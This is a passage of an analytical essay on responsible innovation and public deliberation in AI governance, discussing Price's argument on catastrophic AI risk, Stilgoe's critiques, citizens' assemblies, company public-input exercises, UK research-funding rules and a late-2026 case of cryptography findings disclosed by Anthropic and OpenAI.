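Price's rule is that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He bases this on the consequences of being wrong. Emergency doctors treat many patients who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Similarly, wrongly dismissing an existential risk from AI could lead to eight billion deaths, while wrongly worrying about it takes up money and attention. On this reasoning, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the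 risk aside, and even an expert who thinks catastrophe is unlikely has to ask whether they are sure enough to dismiss it.

Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. He contrasts this with the Space Shuttle, for which NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. Price concludes that institutions should listen to experts with unwelcome warnings, and should discount attacks on the experts' motives unless these bear on their credibility.

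He wants the same community to work on both present harms and catastrophic risk, partly because decisions made now may constrain later ones. Anyone who holds that catastrophic risk should come first must also assume that working on it would reduce it enough to justify giving other problems less attention. The comparison with aviation is also weak, because extinctions can't be counted the way airline accidents can, so it is unclear what evidence would ever permit people to stop worrying.

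Stilgoe's closest reply came six years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), a podcast from a non-profit that works on existential risk. He thought speculative, long-term dangers were getting far too much of the attention, partly because engineers find them interesting. He said scientists who assess a risk tend to frame it as needing a scientific solution. For superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the answer was normally "more AI not less AI", which engineers would deliver without politicians governing it. He also pointed out that people usually cannot assign probabilities to the effects of a new technology, or even list the possible outcomes.

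Stilgoe held the same view in 2024, when *Science* published his editorial *Technological risks are not the end of the world*. In a conference abstract, *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024), he wrote that people were imagining AI's risks in ways that serve "a technoscientific elite". He criticised the new research communities around AI "safety" and "alignment", the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values. In the York lecture, he added that alignment assumes that people agree on a set of values, when their values may conflict.

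None of this really answers Price. A risk may be real even if an elite frames it to suit itself, and nobody can say that the probability of catastrophe is negligible if it cannot be calculated. The complaint about balance is also weaker now than in 2017, when the podcast's host could say that many researchers thought superintelligence impossible or centuries away. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI may become "radically more powerful" within a decade.

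Stilgoe has a stronger case about who should act. Even if Price is right about the risk, it doesn't follow that engineers should decide how much of it everyone else must bear. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) similarly argue that the public "funds and fuels" AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that themselves call it an existential risk.

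### What a citizens' assembly could decide

A citizens' assembly is a group of citizens, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. An assembly could consider how much risk from AI a country should accept, and for what benefits, because this is a question of values that benefits from slow discussion. But it would be a poor way to find out why a model had malfunctioned, which takes specialists who have to work fast and may handle information that would be dangerous to spread.

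Emergencies fall somewhere in between. Nobody can convene an assembly over several weekends during an attack, but an assembly could decide beforehand on what grounds ministers may order a company to withdraw a model. Another could review afterwards whether they kept to those grounds.

Little in Stilgoe's work conflicts with this division. After the Tesla crash, he wanted outside investigators to have the company's data and society to decide what standard of safety to demand. He would probably object to letting experts decide which questions count as technical. In the 2017 podcast, he said that such discussions should be democratised once people see them as legitimately political. People may disagree about when a discussion has become political, as they did over the SPICE balloon.

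*AI and democratic publics* makes a more basic criticism of assemblies, which is that they leave out power. Members chosen by lot meet only for a while, whereas parties, unions and social movements last, so they can bargain, make compromises and hold others to them. The essay describes President Macron's assemblies in France as apparently failing to relieve discontent with democracy, while Landemore cites the French climate convention as evidence that the process works. Both may be right, because the convention's members turned an emissions target into detailed proposals but could not make the government adopt them. Choosing citizens by lot does not close this gap, which responsiveness was meant to close in the 2013 framework.

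### What AI companies have let the public decide

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in May 2023. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes how OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave them $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. One team, Collective Dialogues, asked Americans to draw up guidelines for AI assistants on disputed subjects such as vaccines. Every guideline had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. OpenAI said it would set up a team to build public input into the behaviour of its models.

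The company Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it also trained a model on public input. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, a roughly representative sample, received the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They could vote on proposed rules or add their own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents the exercise as a response to a growing consensus that developers should not alone decide how language models behave.

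Stilgoe welcomed the attempt and acknowledged that the resulting model seemed less biased on standard tests. He also thought that by using the word "constitutional" Anthropic had admitted to doing politics. But the participants voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting". They had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model, who should profit from it or what the law should require. According to Stilgoe, the companies are interested in "questions of design, not regulation", and would like a consensus on human values that they can align their systems with.

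The remark about consensus is a little unfair to OpenAI's teams, one of which devised a method for showing several opposing positions instead of a single average. The rest of his criticism has held up well. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it, with input from a handful of outside experts and from the model itself. Reaching people was not the obstacle, since in a single week in 2025 Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

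### Landemore's plan

Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who helps to design citizens' assemblies, and she advised OpenAI on its grant programme. In August 2026 she proposed a worldwide consultation on what people want AI to do, what nobody should ever allow it to do, and who should govern it. She would prefer to hold assemblies in person in as many countries as possible, but fears that there may not be time. Her plan therefore has three tiers, which run at different speeds:

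- AI models question very large numbers of people through services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, and produce a draft within months that also shows where regions disagree.
- People deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
- Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

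No court could enforce the resulting "constitution". Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades because people can invoke it.

She and Stilgoe both want the public to discuss what AI is for, and both think the companies' experiments are too small. But she is much more willing to start with the companies, and appeals by name to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pay for the consultation and lend their platforms. She acknowledges that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and that *The Economist* found that leading models often express more extreme values than the average person in international surveys. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. I find this less reassuring than she does, since the correction took generations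 and she argues for starting with the companies because time is short. The companies' own models would also write the first draft, which would give them considerable influence over what later assemblies discuss.

### Competence, priorities and purposes

The dispute over who is competent to judge could partly be tested. An organiser could give an assembly a highly technical question, then ask independent specialists to check whether its recommendations depended on mistakes. If they mostly did not, Schmidt's side would have to rely on its argument about speed.

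No such test could settle which risks should take priority, because the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure and on how people weigh a small chance of disaster against smaller but certain harms. Experts can inform that weighing but have no special authority over it, so it is a good subject for an assembly, even one that might side with Price.

The sides are furthest apart on whether the public should decide the purposes of AI or only its limits. Schmidt spoke of guardrails against the worst behaviour, and the companies' exercises mostly concerned rules for chatbots. Stilgoe and Landemore want a public say in what the technology is for. That is harder to arrange for AI than for SPICE, because SPICE had one purpose that people could accept or reject, while the purposes of a language model vary from user to user. An assembly would probably get further with a narrower question,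 such as whether a health service should let AI decide which patients see a doctor first. Limits are easier to write into law, but if the public sets only limits, the companies still choose which problems they work on.

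## The framework in AI research, and whether it can change direction

British research funders have built the 2013 framework into their rules, so many applicants for public AI research funding now have to write about responsible innovation. There is much less evidence that writing about it has changed their research. The SPICE geoengineering project is still the only documented case of responsible innovation changing a project's direction.

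### From the framework to AREA

Owen tried the idea out on funding applications in 2009, before he and his colleagues published a framework. According to the University of Exeter, the EPSRC let him add requirements to a call for research on nanotechnology and carbon capture. Applicants had to identify how their work might affect society and the environment, assess the risks and say who would manage them. The EPSRC had never formally asked applicants to do this before. It approved a general policy in November 2012 and published it in September 2013.

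EPSRC's policy is called AREA, for "anticipate, reflect, engage, act". These are the framework's four dimensions rewritten as instructions, with "engage" standing for inclusion and "act" for responsiveness. In its current guidance, EPSRC tells researchers to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, to reflect on their purposes and motives, to open all this to public debate, and to use what they learn to influence the direction of the research.

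For most researchers, AREA is a recommendation. The EPSRC "does not wish to be prescriptive" about how they follow it, and accepts that detailed consideration may be premature or even unwarranted in some cases. The EPSRC is stricter with students, and the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* describes training as mandatory for PhD students in the council's doctoral training centres. The European Commission gives responsible research and innovation much less prominence in its 2021–2027 research programme than it did before.

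Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) applies the approach to AI more directly. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* describes a five-year programme, led by the University of Southampton, with £31 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes the EPSRC. RAi UK's annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), puts the funding at £35 million and the amount that had gone into projects at more than £17 million. According to RAi UK, Stilgoe holds a post in the part of the programme that coordinates the wider network. In a call for projects starting by May 2024, UKRI named responsible research and innovation as a fundamental principle and looked for teams that would design research with industry and the public.

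The programme has clearly produced work that might not otherwise have been funded. It is harder to tell whether it has changed the AI that other people build. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists at least £3 million in follow-on funding as one measure of success, which suggests that other funders value the research but not that developers have acted on it.

### What applicants must write

In early 2026 UKRI invited universities to bid for a new AI laboratory, with up to £40 million over six years. UKRI's call, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, required the winner to embed the principles of responsible innovation throughout its activities. Applicants addressed this in a 500-word answer on ethics and responsible innovation, a secondary criterion. The primary criteria were the research vision, for which they had four pages, and the team's record, for which they had 2,000 words. The lab must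 also pass a stage-gate before it receives most of the money, and set up an independent advisory board drawn from industry, academia and the government's science department. UKRI let applicants name members of the public as contributors but did not require any on the board.

Responsible innovation was more prominent in UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, a £10 million call for research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings and outputs people can understand. It was one of five assessment areas in the call, which closed in October 2026. But applicants score one another's proposals, and UKRI ruled out projects that were mainly social science, law, policy or ethics, so most assessors are likely to be technical researchers.

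Applicants to both calls had to answer the same question. It required them to identify the ethical issues in their work, explain how they would increase the benefits and reduce harms such as misuse, and say how they would manage this during the project. Anyone who saw no such issues could explain why. The question does not cover whom applicants will consult or what would make them change course, although these are the subjects of AREA's last two steps. An applicant who writes fluently can score well without considering either, though a careful one may well consider both.

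UKRI did set a direction for the new laboratory by telling bidders to work in areas that commercial AI labs were not pursuing. It cited scientific opportunity and national advantage as its reasons. A funder can evidently redirect AI research, and UKRI did so here without citing any public discussion of what AI is for.

Few researchers have checked whether the writing makes a difference. Rose, Shortland and colleagues (2023), in *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, noted that there was little evidence on whether training changes how researchers design technology, and ran a pilot study of AREA. Their survey drew 138 responses from 30 institutions in autumn 2022, 103 of them from PhD students. The respondents chose to take part and described their own practice, so even very positive answers could not show that AREA had changed a project. Owen, Pansera and colleagues have described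 how the EPSRC and its universities took up responsible innovation over a decade, but Owen and Macnaghten, who helped design the framework, are among the authors. A better test would compare what researchers proposed with what they later did, and look for changes they would not have made anyway.

### Three adaptations for AI

In *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research*, Hartman, Ong and colleagues (2025) adapt the framework for projects that use AI in a particular field, such as farming or medicine. They complain that "responsible AI" has no stable definition and leaves unclear who is responsible, for what and to whom. They think the framework's four dimensions work better, especially for bringing affected communities into the research.

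Their proposal has three stages. A team first recruits people from other disciplines and from the communities the system will affect. It then works out which laws and ethical codes apply, examines its own assumptions and chooses measures of success that suit the setting, in addition to standard accuracy scores. Finally, it tries out the system in digital testbeds, where it can find hazards and revise the model, and prepares others to continue the work.

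In 2013, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wanted funders and institutions to change, whereas Hartman and colleagues give most of the work to the project team. They want the team to consider whether AI is the right tool for a farm before the research begins. The team can decide that it is not, but it cannot change the kinds of AI that companies develop. Hartman and colleagues discuss the view that artificial general intelligence will make tailored research unnecessary. They reply that very large models are hard to understand, and that a defect in one passes into every application that relies on it. This is a good reason to be cautious about using such models, but it gives nobody a say in how companies build them. Theirs is also a position paper, and it does not report a trial of the three stages.

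In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) discuss scientists who use AI in their own work. They argue that a tool can help each researcher and still harm research as a whole, because employers can no longer tell a skilled researcher from a skilled user of AI, students skip tasks they would have learned from, and scientists crowd into the same topics. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%.

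Their framework, Responsible Research with AI, reinterprets all four dimensions, as the last column shows.

| 2013 framework | EPSRC's AREA | Castellacci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Anticipate | Monitoring: tracking compliance and the effects of AI use |
| Reflexivity | Reflect | Disclosure: stating how one used AI |
| Inclusion | Engage | Proportionality: rules that poorly funded researchers can afford to follow |
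| Responsiveness | Act | Differentiation: rules that vary with career stage and type of use |

They add a principle of "narrative", under which researchers should tell funders that AI redistributes research work without reducing it, so that nobody uses AI as a reason to cut budgets.

Castellacci and colleagues acknowledge that the older dimensions mainly concerned the direction of research, while theirs concern how the research system runs. Inclusion changes most, because in 2013 it meant that citizens would discuss the purposes of research, while its counterpart, proportionality, only protects researchers from burdensome rules. Disclosure is also narrower than reflexivity, since a scientist can accurately report what a chatbot did without asking whether the work is worth doing. Its advantage is that journals and funders can enforce it, and Castellacci and colleagues think they should, because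 only 1.5% of medical manuscripts mention help from language models. Even so, the shrinking range of topics is a change in the direction of science that nobody chose, and the original framework is better suited to discussing it.

In *Scaffolding Geopolitical Reflection Among Tech Workers*, Reis (2026) applies only the framework's reflexivity dimension, focusing on employees of technology companies. Companies often justify haste by describing a race between countries, and Reis wants employees to examine that justification. They would play an interactive story about technology and power in which an AI system changes the plot after each choice. The system would then assign each player one of about ten "archetypes", inspired by historical technologists and leaders, and colleagues would discuss the results in a workshop of up to an hour.

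This would bring the framework inside companies that no research council funds. But Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wanted people to question their assumptions in public, and a workshop among colleagues is private. The tool is still a design, and Reis leaves open how to measure whether it makes people reflect. Reis also accepts that reflection guarantees nothing and that some employees have little power to act on it.

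### A study of people who build AI

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, studied what happens to ethical concerns while people build AI systems. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who worked on AI to combat human trafficking, for 30 to 90 minutes each. The group included developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and people from civil society and business. The study does not use or test the 2013 framework, but it examines the related question of why people with real ethical commitments do not always build them into their systems.

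Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that a concern could get lost at four points. People might not notice it, might judge something else more important, might lack the means to act, or might fail to make the change last. One person who investigated trafficking online thought that protecting data "at all costs" hindered the cause. Another, who worked on business software, said that "we still need to drive revenue first". A third wanted to spend time with the future users of a prototype but had neither the money nor the mandate, and never finished the prototype.

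Other interviewees had changed their designs. The designers of a chatbot for potential victims assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no accounts, added a quick-exit button and made idle sessions reset after two hours. A team building a tool for workers decided not to collect photographs. One member said that meeting real users could "quickly change the direction we were going", and credited the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

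This gives some support to the framework's ideas that including people can change a technology and that reflection is not enough without the capacity to respond. The evidence is limited because a small group described its own conduct, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch the work or interview survivors. The changes were also about how to build particular tools, and did not settle whether anyone should use AI for this purpose.

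### Power and economic interest

Critics have long objected that a framework for discussion neglects power. *Responsible innovation scholarship*, a review of just over 300 articles in the field's own journal, cites a similar critique from 2014, the year the journal began. A company that dislikes the outcome of a discussion can lobby ministers or carry on regardless. Some scholars of science and technology add that public engagement has become a way for institutions to justify innovation they already wanted.

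The framework's questions about purpose include who benefits, and much of Stilgoe's later work is about corporate power, so Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten did not overlook the problem. But identifying an economic interest does not weaken it. The SPICE panel had power because a funder's money was behind it, and the framework cannot supply that kind of power where it is missing. Do-Ngoc and Carmel similarly warn that consultation can become "participation washing" unless it affects decisions.

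### Companies beyond the funders' reach

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten wrote for public research councils, but companies choose the direction of the most advanced AI. Academic scientists increasingly depend on those companies. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that scientists' adoption of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, was growing by 336% a year, compared with 20% for models with published weights. A council can ask a scientist to reflect on the purpose of a project, but that does not affect the company whose model the scientist uses.

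Supporters can reply that the four dimensions are not limited to public bodies, and that the field's journal has published studies of private firms. This is true, but a firm that adopts the framework voluntarily can drop it when it becomes expensive. A stronger reply is that governments can legislate where they have no grant to withhold, as Britain did for self-driving cars. The law then constrains the company, and the framework helps people decide what the law should require. Public money can also support research that companies neglect, although UKRI's £40 million is unlikely to change what the companies do.

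### Speed

The worry that deliberation is too slow for AI is reasonable. Delay was a major reason the SPICE test ended, and geoengineering research moves far more slowly than AI research.

Deliberating in advance can help, as a citizens' assembly could do for emergencies. A stage-gate does not have to be slow either. UKRI planned to decide on the second stage of its AI laboratory about nine months after the first grant began. These arrangements work when people can see a decision coming, but they are harder to use when a company discovers that an unreleased model can do something dangerous and has to decide quickly whom to tell.

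### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced such a decision in late 2026, after researchers testing unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The responsible innovation framework's questions help to show who was setting the direction in this case, although the companies did not use the framework themselves.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography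 flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

The government may have asked for more. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence. Weeks earlier, the NSA had reportedly asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. When the report appeared, neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, and the joint statement announced no pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the companies and the Trump administration also coordinated their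 public statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

The companies clearly practised anticipation. They test models before release to learn what they can do, and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They were also responsive. They brought forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and urged others to hurry (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). So companies and governments can react quickly to a discovery in AI research, at least when very few people have to agree. But the announced changes concerned access, disclosure and defence, and the companies did not say that they would change the direction of their research.

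The companies showed less reflexivity. They defended the research as best practice in cryptography, where people trust a system because it has survived repeated attacks, and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. Both are sensible arguments for doing the work, but they leave open whether the companies that profit from more powerful models should also decide how far to take such research.

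Inclusion was narrowest of all. The statement mentions only the two companies and the US government as participants in disclosure decisions, although banks, hospitals and governments around the world depend on cryptography. It was reasonable to keep the methods from most of them, since each extra person who knows about a weakness makes an attack more likely, but this does not justify keeping the rules for disclosure secret. Outsiders were later able to read and criticise the SPICE panel's criteria. The companies and the NSA could likewise publish the grounds on which they withhold findings, who can overrule them and when they will review each decision, without revealing any of the mathematics.
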